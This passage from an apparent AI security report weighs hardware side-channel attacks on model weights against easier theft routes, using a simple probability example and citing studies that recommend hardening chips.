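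### How much hardware attacks matter while easier routes remain

Hardware attacks look like a minor risk to AI companies today. A thief who can bribe an employee or steal a password has little reason to spend months learning to read a GPU's emissions. Shielding GPUs would also do little for a company that leaves copies of its weights on poorly protected servers.

The opposing argument is that attackers will turn to hardware as companies close the easier routes. If a is the chance that an attacker succeeds by an easier route and h the chance of success through hardware, and the two are independent, the overall chance is

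1 − (1 − a)(1 − h)

As an invented example, suppose the risk from easier routes is 30% and the risk from hardware is 2%. The overall risk is 31.4%, and removing the hardware risk would lower it by only 1.4 percentage points. If better security cuts the risk from easier routes to 1%, the overall risk falls to about 3%, and hardware accounts for roughly two-thirds of it. Hardware's share would grow in the same way whenever easier routes become much safer and hardware does not.

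Analysts who focus on state attackers already recommend preparing for side-channel attacks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that standards outside classified sites rarely recommend enough protection against emissions. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* calls hardening AI chips against side channels a critical but neglected area of research. Thiergart and colleagues add that new security features take years to design into a chip, so a company needs to request them before its other defences are finished.

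A company whose employees can still copy its model weights should fix that before defending against hardware attacks. Hardware defenses should come first for a model inside a camera, car or robot, because the buyer has the device and can spend as long as necessary attacking it.
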